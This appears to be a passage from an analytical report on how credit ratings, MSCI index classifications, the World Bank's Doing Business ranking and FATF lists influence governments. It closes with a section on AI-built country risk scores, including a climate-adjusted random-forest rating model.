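In December 2011, just before a summit on the debt crisis, S&P threatened to downgrade 15 euro-area governments, including Germany's, within 90 days. The French finance minister, François Baroin, complained that the warning ignored Franco-German proposals for stricter budget rules. He also said France's rating would depend heavily on the summit, according to SAnews' *Ratings agency warns of downgrades in Europe* (2011). Chancellor Angela Merkel answered that what an agency does is its own responsibility.

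The leaders agreed on tighter budget rules, which became a treaty in 2012. France and Germany had wanted such rules before the warning, so S&P deserves little credit for them. S&P still downgraded nine of the countries in January 2012, including France and Austria, which lost their AAA ratings. It said the leaders had treated the crisis mainly as one of overspending, and that austerity alone could defeat itself by reducing incomes and tax receipts.

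France's ten-year yield fell from about 3% to 2% during 2012 despite the downgrade. Spain's rose above 7.5% in July, then started to fall when Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. In September the ECB announced a plan to buy the bonds of governments that accepted a reform programme. S&P cut Spain's rating two notches to BBB- in October, yet the yield ended the year near 5.3%. Investors evidently gave more weight to the ECB's promise than to S&P's grade.

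By September 2025 S&P had raised Spain and Portugal to A+. A month later it cut France to the same grade.

### France since 2024

French governments have mostly agreed with the agencies that the deficit is too large, but they haven't found enough votes to reduce it. S&P downgraded France in May 2024. That November, as Prime Minister Michel Barnier sought support for an austerity budget, news outlets reported that France was paying more to borrow than Greece. Layna Mosley and Peter Rosendorff write in Good Authority that parliament removed Barnier within days and that Moody's then cut the rating.

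Fitch cut France to A+ in September 2025, after parliament removed another prime minister who had proposed large savings. In October the next prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, won the votes his government needed to stay in office by suspending an increase in the pension age, a departure from the policy the agencies preferred. S&P announced its own cut to A+ the same week.

A year later the pressure came mainly from bond investors and protesters. On 22 October 2026 France's ten-year yield reached 5.11%, and its spread over German bonds was about 174 basis points, the widest since November 2011, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026). None of the three agencies had lowered France's rating for a year. Ma reports in *France's latest debt warning describes a country where governance is breaking down* (2026) that students started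 the protests over a lack of investment in education, and others joined over the cost of living.

The next day, Moody's kept its Aa3 rating and negative outlook but warned that the protests could limit attempts to reduce the deficit. Fitch then changed its outlook to negative, and the government repeated that it was an "absolute necessity" to pass a budget by the end of the year, according to Euronews' *France aims for 'responsible' 2027 budget as Fitch downgrades outlook* (2026). S&P also changed its outlook to negative in November. It expects a deficit of 5.3% of GDP in 2027, while the finance minister, Roland Lescure, wants no more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *S&P affirms France's sovereign credit rating, revises outlook to negative* (2026).

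The high yields will hurt the budget slowly, because French debt takes about 8.5 years on average to fall due. If all of it carried 5.1% interest and GDP grew by 2.5% a year, including inflation, the formula given earlier implies that France would need a primary surplus of about 3% of GDP to keep its debt ratio from rising above 119%. France is far from that now, but it has years to close the gap, and yields may fall before then. On 3 December the spread briefly reached a two-month low after polls showed gains for David Lisnard, a pro-business presidential candidate, according to Euronews' *French bonds rally as David Lisnard gains in presidential polls* (2026).

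### The Philippines in 2026

In April 2026, during an oil price shock caused by the war in Iran, S&P lowered the Philippines' outlook from positive to stable, and Fitch lowered its outlook for the country from stable to negative. Neither agency changed the grade, so the decisions triggered no automatic rules.

*On ratings outlook downgrades* (2026), by the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group critical of the government, argued that officials were too concerned with pleasing the agencies. The government had set a target of an A rating. It had announced 238 billion pesos for its response to the oil shock, but IBON said most of this was relabeled aid already in the budget. IBON wanted new subsidies for transport workers, farmers and poor families, financed partly by taxes on billionaires and windfall profits.

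These taxes could pay for the relief without widening the deficit. But an agency might doubt that the government could collect the money, or that it would end the subsidies once oil became cheaper. Barta and Johnston found that agencies penalise entitlements even when the deficit is unchanged, which gives some reason for that concern, although their data cover only rich countries.

IBON doesn't show that the agencies prevented the extra relief. The government's restraint began before the outlook changes. Public debt had also reached 63.2% of GDP in 2025, the highest in 20 years, which could make a finance minister cautious regardless of ratings.

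### Which governments can defy a downgrade

Japan's case suggests three protections. A government that borrows in its own currency can't run out of it unless its central bank refuses to help. Domestic lenders have bills to pay in that currency and less reason to move their money abroad. A central bank can also buy bonds when private investors sell them. The table compares the other cases with Japan, using approximate shares.

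| Case | Currency of the debt | Lenders | Central bank | Borrowing costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2002 | Own | About 95% residents | Buying bonds | Fell |
| United States, 2011 | Own | Half foreign | Short-term rates near zero | Fell |
| United States, 2023 and 2025 | Own | 30% foreign | Reducing its bond holdings | Rose at first, for several reasons |
| South Africa, 2017–20 | 90% own | Up to two fifths of rand bonds foreign-owned | Mainly fighting inflation | Rose, partly before the downgrades |
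| Spain, 2012 | Shared | Large foreign share | Promised conditional help from September | Rose, then fell |
| France, 2024–26 | Shared | More than half foreign | Help depends partly on EU budget rules | Rose |

The United States lacked the second protection in 2011, since foreigners held about half of its debt, but investors around the world want dollar bonds in a crisis. South Africa had the first protection, because most of its debt was in rand, and still paid heavily. Mosley and Rosendorff note that investors use shortcuts, such as whether they class a country as an "emerging" market and how risky its neighbours are. Borrowing in rand doesn't remove the "emerging" label from South Africa.

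Britain also fits the pattern badly, and the agencies played little part in its policy reversal. It borrows in its own currency, mostly from residents, and has its own central bank. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Government bond yields jumped, and the Bank of England bought bonds for about two weeks to protect pension funds. After yields had risen, S&P and Fitch lowered their outlooks but not their ratings. The government still abandoned most of the tax cuts within four weeks.

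Inflation helps to explain the difference. In Japan in 2002 and the United States in 2011, the central bank could hold interest rates down without much fear of rising prices. In Britain inflation was about 10%, and prolonged bond buying by the central bank would have undermined the effort to reduce it. A government's ability to defy a rating may therefore disappear when inflation returns, even if its currency and lenders stay the same. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they fit this explanation better than one based only on whether a government borrows in its own currency.

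The protections also have a drawback. A central bank that keeps buying bonds to support a government may cause inflation or weaken the currency, and residents then pay higher prices instead of higher taxes.

### Removing ratings from American law

Top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and American lawmakers then tried to make ratings less important. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness.

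For foreign government bonds, bank regulators replaced private ratings with the OECD's country risk classifications, which run from 0 to 7 and come from the work of export credit agencies. Banks still had to use an outside score, which shows how hard it is to write a capital rule without one, because regulators want a measure that banks can't adjust themselves.

Another part of the act made agencies liable as experts when a bond's official prospectus included their ratings, and the agencies immediately refused to let issuers include them. Rules for publicly sold asset-backed securities required the prospectus to disclose ratings, so new sales stopped. The SEC suspended the requirement within days so that sales could resume.

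The act didn't cover private contracts, so fund mandates and index rules could still refer to ratings. *Dancing to Their Tune* quotes Barta's 2022 judgement that the three large agencies were "just as influential (and profitable) as ever". Their market shares support this, although Kladakis and Skouralis found that growth suffered less after downgrades once countries had tightened regulation. The reforms may have weakened the effects of a rating without creating a rival to it.

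### The EU's rules on agencies

European governments had more direct complaints about sovereign ratings. The EU began to register agencies after the crisis and made ESMA their supervisor in 2011. Rules adopted in 2013 introduced the fixed review dates and required agencies to announce the results when EU markets are closed, usually on a Friday evening. An agency that acts between those dates has to explain why, as Moody's did when it downgraded France in December 2024.

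The 2013 rules also forbid agencies to announce changes for a group of countries without a report on each, apparently in response to warnings like S&P's to the 15 euro-area governments. Agencies may not recommend policies to governments, but they can still say what would lead to a downgrade, which a finance minister can easily read as advice. In November 2026, for example, S&P said that continued large deficits could lead it to downgrade France.

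Investors and governments also hoped that a European agency would provide an independent opinion. Scope began issuing ratings in 2012, and the ECB agreed in 2023 to use them when deciding which bonds to accept as collateral. According to a German report cited by ISS Africa, Scope has less than 1% of the global market and has not yet lowered borrowing costs for European issuers.

### Central banks that waived their own thresholds

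The ECB suspended its minimum rating requirement for Greek government bonds in 2010 and for Irish and Portuguese ones in 2011. It suspended the Portuguese requirement two days after Moody's cut the country to Ba2.

The waivers let local banks keep using these bonds as collateral for cash from the central bank. They did not make private investors willing to lend, and Portugal's ten-year yield still rose above 15% in January 2012.

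The waivers did not give the governments more freedom either, because each one depended on a rescue programme agreed with the EU and the IMF. In February 2015, after Greek voters elected a government that opposed the rescue programme, the ECB withdrew Greece's waiver, saying it could no longer assume that the programme review would succeed. Greek banks then had to rely on more expensive emergency loans. Under the waiver, Greece had not depended on a private score, but it faced a similar penalty for departing from its official lenders' conditions.

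The ECB was more generous during the pandemic. In April 2020 it promised to keep accepting most bonds that had been investment grade earlier that month, provided they stayed at BB or above. Days later, Fitch cut Italy to BBB-, the lowest grade allowed under the old rule. The ECB was also buying government bonds on a huge scale, and Italian yields fell over the following months. Italy did not have to accept a rescue programme in return. But the relief was temporary, and only the ECB could decide how long it lasted.

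### The African Credit Rating Agency

African governments have instead created their own agency. The African Union gave its African Peer Review Mechanism a mandate to work on credit ratings in 2017, and by 2019 African institutions had begun to study whether a new agency was feasible (Daniel Cash, *Africa's New Credit Agency*, allAfrica, 2026). The Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) formally opened in Mauritius on 7 October 2026 and plans to rate governments, regional authorities and companies.

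The founders of the Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) have tried to limit governments' influence over it. Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026) describes AfCRA as self-funded and driven by the private sector, and governments may not own shares in it. But if AfCRA depends on fees from the governments it rates, it will have the same reason as the large agencies to avoid unpopular downgrades, and fewer other clients to make up for lost fees.

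Supporters expect AfCRA to understand African economies better, especially the informal businesses that official data miss. It could also rate the 23 African countries not rated by the three large agencies. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, said Africa wanted fair ratings, not favourable ones. The interest rates at stake are high. According to OECD estimates reported in eNCA's *Africa launches own credit agency in bid for cheaper borrowing* (2026), African borrowers paid about $9 a year on each $100 borrowed in international markets in 2024, compared with $6.50 in Latin America and $4.70 in emerging Asia.

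Critics doubt that investors will trust AfCRA's ratings. David Lubin of Chatham House asked whether Africa would be marking its own homework. Jacob Oreki, a management consultant in Kenya, told AFP that if the agency won't downgrade an African government, "markets will treat it as advocacy". AfCRA therefore needs to give some of the governments that wanted it lower ratings than they hoped for, and a few early downgrades would improve its reputation more than any rule about shareholders.

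Even a trusted AfCRA would have little automatic effect at first. A higher grade from it would change a bank's capital requirement only if the bank's supervisor recognised the agency, and would help a government's bonds qualify for a fund or index only if the fund's mandate or the index rules counted its ratings. Scope needed more than ten years to win the ECB's recognition.

The African Union says AfCRA is meant to add to the existing agencies, not replace them. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chairperson of the African Union Commission, warned at the launch that the agency alone would not significantly reduce Africa's cost of capital, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026). Hanan Morsy, a senior official at the UN commission, put Africa's excess interest payments at about $75 billion a year. Her figure is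 close to UNDP's $74.5 billion, which was not an annual amount, so AfCRA may face expectations it can't meet.

### What case records leave out

Contested downgrades are a poor sample for judging how ratings affect governments. Emerging and developing economies received more than 95% of sovereign downgrades in 2020, according to *Dancing to Their Tune*, but most of the famous disputes involve rich countries. A government that has to sell bonds next month has more to lose by insulting an agency than one that can borrow cheaply, so these cases probably make defiance look more common than it is.

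Policies that ministers never proposed are even harder to find. If an official drops a child benefit from a draft budget because the country might lose its investment grade, no vote or downgrade follows. Kenya's hesitation over the debt suspension is known mainly because its treasury secretary explained it publicly. Draft budgets and cabinet papers could reveal similar decisions, but governments often keep them secret for decades.

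A government can also give up many policies at once by adopting a binding fiscal rule. More than 40 middle-income developing countries have adopted such rules, which rating agencies tend to welcome in their reports. Officials may then cite the law as their reason for rejecting new spending, even if lawmakers passed it partly out of concern for ratings. But lawmakers often have other reasons to limit deficits, so researchers can't attribute every rejected programme to the agencies.

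## Case records of market indices and country rankings

Governments also receive scores that have little to do with their debts. Index providers sort countries by how easily foreigners can trade shares there, the World Bank used to rank them on business regulation, and an intergovernmental body lists those with weak controls on money laundering. Only the first makes funds buy or sell a country's shares automatically, so comparing the three helps to separate the effect of investment flows from the effect of reputation.

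### How an index provider classifies a country

MSCI, an American company, publishes share indices. It invests no money itself, but its emerging-markets index covers some $10 trillion of shares, according to The Jakarta Post's *What is MSCI and what has it done to Indonesia's stock market?* (2026). In its classification framework, MSCI (2026) sorts countries into developed, emerging and frontier markets, and calls those outside all three groups standalone markets.

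MSCI applies three criteria. National income matters only for the developed class, which requires income per head at least 25% above the World Bank's high-income threshold for three years running. A large country can easily meet the size criterion. An emerging market needs three companies each worth about $3.9 billion or more, with about $2 billion of shares that outsiders can buy. The shares must also trade often enough.

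The third criterion, accessibility, is mostly a matter of judgement. MSCI asks international investors how easily they can buy shares, move money in and out, and get company information in English. It also considers how promptly the authorities enforce the law and how often the government has intervened against foreign investors. A market's classification therefore depends partly on government policy. In its June 2026 review, MSCI (2026) told South Korea that trading in its currency was still too restricted for developed status, and warned Bangladesh that it might lose frontier status if it brought back minimum share prices.

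A company's weight in an index depends on its free float, which MSCI's *Consultation on Certain Topics Related to Free Float* (2025) defines as the portion of shares available for trading in the open market. If a family declares that it owns 60% of a company worth $10 billion, the index counts the company at $4 billion. But if the family's associates secretly hold half of the remaining shares, only $2 billion is available to trade, and index funds compete for scarce shares at inflated prices.

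A change of class forces trades, much as a bond mandate tied to a rating does. A $10 billion fund that copies the emerging-markets index, with 1% of its money in Indonesia, holds $100 million of Indonesian shares. If Indonesia leaves the index, the fund has to sell all of them. Frontier funds would buy some if the country moved down one class, though they manage far less money. They would not buy if it became a standalone market, because standalone markets belong to neither index. Managers who choose their own shares could stay invested, but their Indonesian shares would be outside the benchmark their clients judge them by.

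Investors pay MSCI's fees, some of which depend on how much money tracks its indices. A government therefore can't punish MSCI by cancelling a contract, the way Turkey punished S&P. MSCI has more reason to worry about funds that find an index hard to copy than about governments.

### How much money follows the weights

Raddatz, Schmukler and Williams (2017) measured the "benchmark effect" in *International Asset Allocations and Capital Flows*, using monthly data on mutual funds from 1996 to 2014. On average, benchmark weights explained about 70% of how funds divided their money between countries, and they mattered even for funds that choose their own investments.

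A growing economy, for example, can both raise a country's weight in an index and lead funds to invest more there. The researchers therefore looked at weight changes that index providers made for technical reasons and announced in advance. Funds adjusted their holdings mostly when a change took effect, and less when it was announced.

When MSCI promoted Israel from emerging to developed market in 2010, the country's weight fell from about 3% of the emerging-markets index to less than 0.5% of the much larger developed-markets index. Funds that followed the emerging-markets index had to sell, and developed-market funds didn't buy enough to offset those sales. Israel lost foreign investment because its classification had improved, which is hard to explain by anything investors had learned about its economy.

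Bond indices have a similar effect on government borrowing. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2019 estimated that the money benchmarked to the main emerging-market bond indices had quadrupled in ten years to $800 billion. Flows of this money were three to five times as sensitive to global financial conditions as cross-border portfolio investment in general. A government whose bonds join an index may thus borrow more cheaply in calm years but lose funding when investors leave emerging markets as a group, whatever its own policies.

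### Indonesia from January to June 2026

On 27 January 2026 MSCI announced that investors could not tell who really owned many Indonesian shares and suspected some traders of coordinating to move prices. According to the text reprinted in Caproasia's *Indonesia Stock Exchange (IDX) Free Float Requirement Update* (2026), MSCI stopped adding Indonesian companies to its indices or raising their weights. It warned that if the authorities did not improve disclosure by May, it might lower Indonesia's weight or downgrade the country to frontier status.

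The main Jakarta share index fell 7.35% the next day. The day after, its two-day loss reached 16.7%, but it recovered most of the second day's loss by the close. WongPartnership's *Proposed Indonesian Capital Market Reforms in Response to MSCI's Interim Freeze* (2026) put the sell-off at $80 billion. The head of the stock exchange, Iman Rachman, resigned on 30 January, and several senior officials at the financial regulator, OJK, also left.

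Regulators had by then promised to double the minimum free float for listed companies from 7.5% to 15%. Caproasia reported that 267 of about 900 companies fell short. Those companies would have to issue shares, sell stakes, or buy out their other shareholders and leave the exchange. MSCI had asked for better information about owners. Wirayani and Vishnoi (2026) noted in *Indonesia exchange CEO steps down as MSCI reform pressure mounts* that MSCI sets no minimum free float for classifying a country's market. Its 15% rule applies to individual shares. The government had responded within two days with a costly reform that went beyond the request.

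MSCI put off its decision on Indonesian equities in April, as Ghifari (2026) reported in *MSCI extends final call on RI equities to June review*. On 18 June it lowered Indonesia's score for information flow to negative, according to Zawya's *MSCI raises new Indonesia transparency concerns ahead of emerging markets verdict* (2026). By 23 June, Indonesia had agreed to disclose every shareholder with more than 1% of a company and to flag companies whose shares were concentrated among a few holders. MSCI that day called the reforms a step in the right direction and extended the deadline to November to see whether the new rules worked in practice. It gave Turkey a similar warning about funds with close ties to the small companies whose shares they held.

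### The October proposal and the president's reply

On 15 October, without waiting until November, MSCI proposed to downgrade Indonesia two steps, to standalone market status. It argued that frontier status would not reflect how serious the problems were. Only three other markets have faced a two-step downgrade since 1997, according to CNA's *Why is Indonesia facing a rare MSCI downgrade and what's at stake?* (2026).

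Jakarta shares fell 10% to a six-year low in early trading the morning after MSCI's announcement, and the rupiah weakened to 18,000 per dollar. The Straits Times reported in *MSCI prepares to remove Indonesia from global indexes* (2026) that the regulator's chief, Friderica Widyasari Dewi, had met MSCI that week and had not expected the announcement. The market lost about $82 billion in two days.

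President Prabowo Subianto accused MSCI of trying to frighten the country. "Indonesia is not afraid of anyone and will not flinch," he told his cabinet on 21 October, as Soeriaatmadja (2026) reported in *Prabowo vows Indonesia will not be ‘frightened’ by MSCI*. That evening, the regulator gave details of the largest fines in its history, 2.1 trillion rupiah (about $117 million). It had announced the fines the day after MSCI's proposal and described them as part of the market reforms.

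Indonesia penalised the bank JPMorgan in 2015 for recommending that investors hold fewer Indonesian bonds, and again in 2017 after a similar recommendation on shares. The government has less leverage over MSCI, which doesn't depend on it for business. In November Prabowo instead spent more than an hour on a call with MSCI's chief executive, Henry Fernandez. *MSCI Discussed Avoiding Indonesia Downgrade with Prabowo, Dalio* (Winarto, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investor Ray Dalio arranged the call.

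Bloomberg's sources said Fernandez had been willing to consider alternatives to the downgrade. MSCI denied this on 24 November and said its proposal had not changed, according to AsiaOne's *MSCI denies softer stance on Indonesia's market status, review ongoing* (2026). Investors can comment until 30 April 2027, and MSCI expects to announce its decision by 30 June, as Perwitasari (2026) reported in *MSCI Says No Decision Made On Indonesia Market Downgrade Proposal*.

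The regulator has kept complying. On 21 November it ordered the people behind three manipulation schemes to give up 24 billion rupiah, about $1.3 million. Critics quoted in *Indonesia steps up enforcement on stock ‘fryer’* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) said the campaign was catching small players and missing the large ones. On 3 December Hasan Fawzi, a senior OJK official, said that Indonesia was not trying to deny or dispute MSCI's points, and that the reforms were moving from new rules to stricter enforcement (*อินโดนีเซียเร่งปราบปรามการปั่นหุ้น หลัง MSCI กังวลเรื่องความโปร่งใส*, from the Thai news service RYT9).

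### Whether the complaints were justified

The October fines are the best evidence for MSCI's side. According to AsiaOne's *Indonesia issues record fines to companies over stock market violations* (2026), the regulator found that one firm had manipulated the shares of the energy and mining company Dian Swastatika, which sharply raised their price. It also found that parties linked to the controlling shareholders of two other companies had hidden those links and taken a large portion of the shares before they were first sold to the public. MSCI's indices included all three companies until earlier in the year, so funds that copied the indices had bought their shares.

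Other index providers had similar doubts. FTSE Russell (2026) continued to postpone Indonesian additions and increases in free float at its September review. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Country Classification 2026 2027 Watchlist* (2026) names Indonesia and Turkey as candidates for special measures or frontier status. The agreement among the three providers is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because they serve many of the same investors and probably heard the same complaints.

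It is less clear whether the problems justified a two-step downgrade, which would also take index investors away from companies with honest accounts and widely held shares. Angus Mackintosh, an analyst at Aletheia Capital, thought the proposal heavy-handed and unrepresentative of most listed companies, although he agreed that Indonesia had failed to punish obvious manipulation. Some of MSCI's clients also objected. On a call hosted by the bank UBS, investors asked whether Indonesia could stay an emerging market, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in EconoTimes' *MSCI Proposes Moving Indonesia Indexes to Standalone Status* (2026).

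### What investors feared for other reasons

By late November the Jakarta index had fallen more than 40% since MSCI's first warning, but MSCI can't have caused all of the decline. The index fell about 8% in the two days after the January warning, and in late November it was still nearly 10% below its level before the October warning. Together these falls come to about 17%. Some of the remaining decline may also reflect the long wait for a decision, which kept buyers away.

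Investors had other worries about Indonesia. Before MSCI said anything, the country's deficit was widening, its finance minister had left suddenly, and foreign funds had sold its bonds for three months in a row. *MSCI delays Indonesia’s market status review until November* (Wirayani and Toh, 2026) also lists the war in Iran, fears that the state would take control of commodity exports, and a corruption investigation at the agency behind Prabowo's free-meals programme. Moody's and Fitch had lowered their rating outlooks to negative, citing less credible policymaking.

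None of these appears in MSCI's demands, which concern who owns shares, how they trade and whether the regulator punishes cheating. Prabowo could satisfy MSCI and still run a larger deficit. The case is therefore good evidence that an index provider can get a country to change its financial regulation within days, but not that it can get a country to change its budget.

The downgrade could still affect the budget indirectly. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, worried less about share prices than about the currency, which would weaken if foreign investors sold and took their money out of the country. A weaker rupiah makes Indonesia's foreign-currency debt more expensive to repay.

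Indonesia also has little bargaining power, because it makes up only about 1% of the emerging-markets index. Funds could drop it with little effect on their portfolios. Removing China, Taiwan or India would change the whole index, and MSCI's clients would have much more reason to resist.

### The Doing Business ranking

From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports measured how hard it was to run a small or medium-sized company. Local lawyers and accountants answered questions about a standard imaginary firm, such as how many steps it needed to register and how many days a building permit took. The Bank turned the answers into scores. From 2005 it also used them to rank countries, eventually covering 190 countries, but a drop in rank did not require any fund to sell its investments.

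Dozens of governments set up committees to improve their position in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and it reached 28th in the last edition.

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded to being publicly ranked by reforming the rules that the Bank measured. In its survey experiment with professional investors, a country's rank affected how they saw its investment opportunities. The paper also found that the ranking gave politicians and officials a shared target in India, where several ministries worked together to raise the country's rank.

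Some of these governments might have reformed without a ranking, since many wanted to attract business anyway. But that wouldn't explain why officials concentrated on the items the ranking measured.

Investors' survey answers also differ from what they invest. Jayasuriya (2011), in *Improvements in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Rankings*, found that countries that climbed tended to attract more foreign investment, but the effect was not significant among developing countries alone. The governments that tried hardest to climb may have gained little investment. The ranking seems to have influenced governments mainly through prestige and by giving officials an improved number to show ministers.

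#### How people gamed it

A government could climb the ranking without making life easier for most companies. The Bank measured only the largest city in most countries, and two cities in the most populous ones, so reforms in Delhi and Mumbai were enough to raise India's rank. It also recorded mainly what the law required of a firm that followed every rule. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared these figures with what companies reported in surveys and found almost no relationship. Where officials make private deals with firms, shortening the legal procedure may change very little.

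Changes in method could also change a country's rank. Sandefur and Wadhwa (2018), of the think tank Center for Global Development, recalculated India's results with a consistent method and found that most of its celebrated rise to 100th place disappeared.

The World Bank suspended its Doing Business report in 2020 after finding irregular data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership, which was seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. China ranked 78th in that edition, and the Bank's correction moved it to 85th. Staff also changed Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that the country replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries.

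Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and later head of the IMF, denied putting improper pressure on staff, and the IMF's board kept her in office. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021. Its successor, *Business Ready*, surveys companies as well as experts and gives no overall ranking.

Seven places is a small change for a country the size of China, whose investors have many other sources of information. Yet the Bank's leadership became involved in a government's rank during a negotiation over capital, which suggests how much prestige the rank carried. The case also exposed a different conflict of interest from the one at rating agencies. Governments didn't pay for their rank, but they owned the organisation that published it.

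### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Teams of officials from other countries assess each government, and the FATF publishes two lists. It asks members to take measures against countries on the short "black list", such as North Korea and Iran. Countries on the longer "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates, and the listing carries no penalty of its own.

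Banks, however, treat a listing as a warning. A bank that moves dirty money can face enormous fines, so it may check payments from a listed country more closely, charge more for them or close the accounts of the country's banks. The European Union has since made extra checks a legal requirement for payments involving countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) studies what governments did after the FATF began its current listing process in 2010. Listed countries were more likely than others to adopt laws criminalizing terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standards. Morse attributes this largely to banks and investors, who give governments a reason to comply that the FATF couldn't provide alone. Thailand, for example, passed such a law in early 2013, a year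 after the FATF had singled it out for slow progress, and left the list that June.

The FATF doesn't list countries at random, and those it lists have more laws left to pass. They also promise the FATF a plan with deadlines, so some would have changed their laws under diplomatic pressure even if no bank had reacted. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that listing speeds up legislation than of how much of the pressure came from markets.

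Other research suggests that grey-listing can greatly reduce capital inflows, even though the list carries no formal penalties. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that inflows to emerging and developing countries fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when they joined the grey list. They used machine learning to choose among many possible control variables, but the controls could miss a political crisis that both weakened a country's supervision and drove investors away. The estimate could therefore be too high, though even half that drop would be large.

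Governments can game the FATF's ratings by passing laws that they don't enforce. The FATF found in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that far fewer used them effectively. It has assessed results as well as laws since 2013, which makes gaming harder. South Africa amended several laws in a hurry at the end of 2022, but the FATF still put the country on its grey list in February 2023 and did not remove it until October 2025, after it had conducted more investigations and improved supervision.

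Compliance can also do harm. In 2021 the FATF began to study the unintended effects of its standards, including banks dropping poor customers and governments using the rules against charities and critics. A government with authoritarian aims may welcome an outside standard that gives it a reason to inspect its opponents' accounts.

### Money, shame and gaming

| Score | Main cost of a bad score | Typical response | How people gamed it |
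|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Dearer borrowing, forced sales at some grades | Some governments borrow less before elections | Governments hid debt, as in Senegal |
| MSCI's market classes | Sales by index funds, a weaker currency | New disclosure rules and fines in Indonesia | Insiders hid who held shares |
| *Doing Business* | Lost prestige | Reforms of the rules that the Bank measured | Reforms on paper, altered data at the Bank |
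| FATF lists | Stricter and costlier service from foreign banks | New criminal laws | Laws without enforcement |

Ratings and MSCI's classes influence governments mostly through money, though politicians also find a downgrade embarrassing. *Doing Business* worked mostly through prestige. The grey list started as a form of shaming, and banks later made it financially costly. An outside score can therefore influence a government without a capital rule or a fund mandate. If enough lenders use the score to protect themselves, they can create a similar penalty without anyone planning it.

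*Doing Business* was probably the easiest of the four to game, partly because it measured laws, which a government can change quickly. Rating agencies, by contrast, look at debt, and funds find out whether they can sell their shares. It may also matter who loses when a score is wrong. Index funds complained to MSCI because they lost money when insiders hid their holdings, but few people lost money directly when *Doing Business* ranked China seven places too high. Four cases are too few to prove this explanation, and investors have missed hidden government debt even when they had good reason to look for it.

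Whether a score is a rank or a fixed standard also matters for lock-in. A rank depends on what other countries do. If nine of Ardonia's neighbours cut the time needed to register a company and Ardonia does nothing, it falls nine places although its own rules are no worse. If all ten leave their rules alone, none of them falls behind the others. A ranking therefore meets the third condition for lock-in by construction, because refusing to reform harms a country less when others refuse too. A fixed standard like the FATF's doesn't have this effect unless banks become less willing to avoid listed countries as the list grows.

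## Tests of country risk scores made by AI

Analysts and committees produced nearly all the scores described so far. Software can score every country every day at little cost, and researchers have tested several ways of doing it. How much a test proves depends on what the researchers count as a correct answer.

| Type of model | Correct answer | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a rating agency | The grade the agency gave | The agency may have been wrong |
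| Predicts market prices or defaults | The later price, or whether the government paid | Investors may have been wrong, and few governments default |
| Language model asked for its judgement | An expert's answer, a later outcome or another model's answer | The result depends on which of these the researchers choose |

A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers to questions.

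### Ratings adjusted for climate change

The best-known model that imitates a credit rating agency estimates how climate change would affect the ratings of 108 countries. Economists led by a team at East Anglia and Cambridge built it in four steps. The University of East Anglia's *Climate Change and Sovereign Credit Ratings* describes these steps.

1. They collected the economic figures that matter in S&P's methodology, along with the grades S&P gave between 2015 and 2020, and trained a model to predict the grades from the figures.
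2. They adjusted the figures for the damage that warming would do to each economy.
3. They fed the adjusted figures into the same model, which returned a new grade for each country.
4. They converted the change in grade into extra interest for governments and companies.

The model is a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income per head is above $12,000 and whether debt is below 60% of GDP. The computer picks the questions that best separate high grades from low ones. Suppose a tree groups Ardonia with four past cases that S&P rated BBB, BBB-, BBB- and BB+. The tree's prediction is their average, BBB-. The forest grows hundreds of trees, each from a random part of the data, and averages their predictions so that no single tree has much influence. If warming pushes Ardonia's income below $12,000, some trees will move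 it to a group with worse grades, and the average will fall.

If emissions keep rising, the model predicts that 63 countries will lose about one notch each by 2030. By 2100 the number grows to 80, with Chile, China, Slovakia, Malaysia, Mexico, India, Peru and Canada among the worst affected.

| Emissions | Average downgrade by 2100 | Extra interest a year, governments | Extra interest a year, companies |
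|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.65 notches | $22–33 billion | $7–13 billion |
| High | 2.48 notches, in 80 countries | $137–205 billion | $36–63 billion |

These are predictions of how S&P would grade a poorer economy if S&P still rated countries as it did from 2015 to 2020. They assume that S&P would treat income lost to heat like income lost for any other reason, and it might not. Patrycja Klusak, who led the research, said in The Star's *Climate risk threatens credit ratings for dozens of countries* (2026) that even now climate risk "isn't mechanically embedded in sovereign ratings". A random forest also handles conditions outside its training data poorly, because it predicts by averaging grades from that data. If warming does more damage to a country than any country suffered in those six years, the model can only grade it like the worst cases in the data.

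In *The Adaptation Imperative*, Burke, Mohaddes and Raissi (2026) added the effect of adaptation, meaning measures such as sea walls that reduce the damage from warming. They fed estimates of lost income into an IMF model of public finances and used another random forest to turn the results into ratings. If the world meets the Paris climate goals, ratings hardly change. With high emissions and slow adaptation, G20 countries' ratings fall by up to 2.8 notches by 2100, and by up to six in the worst simulations. Natural disasters could lower the ratings of highly vulnerable emerging economies by one to three notches by 2050.

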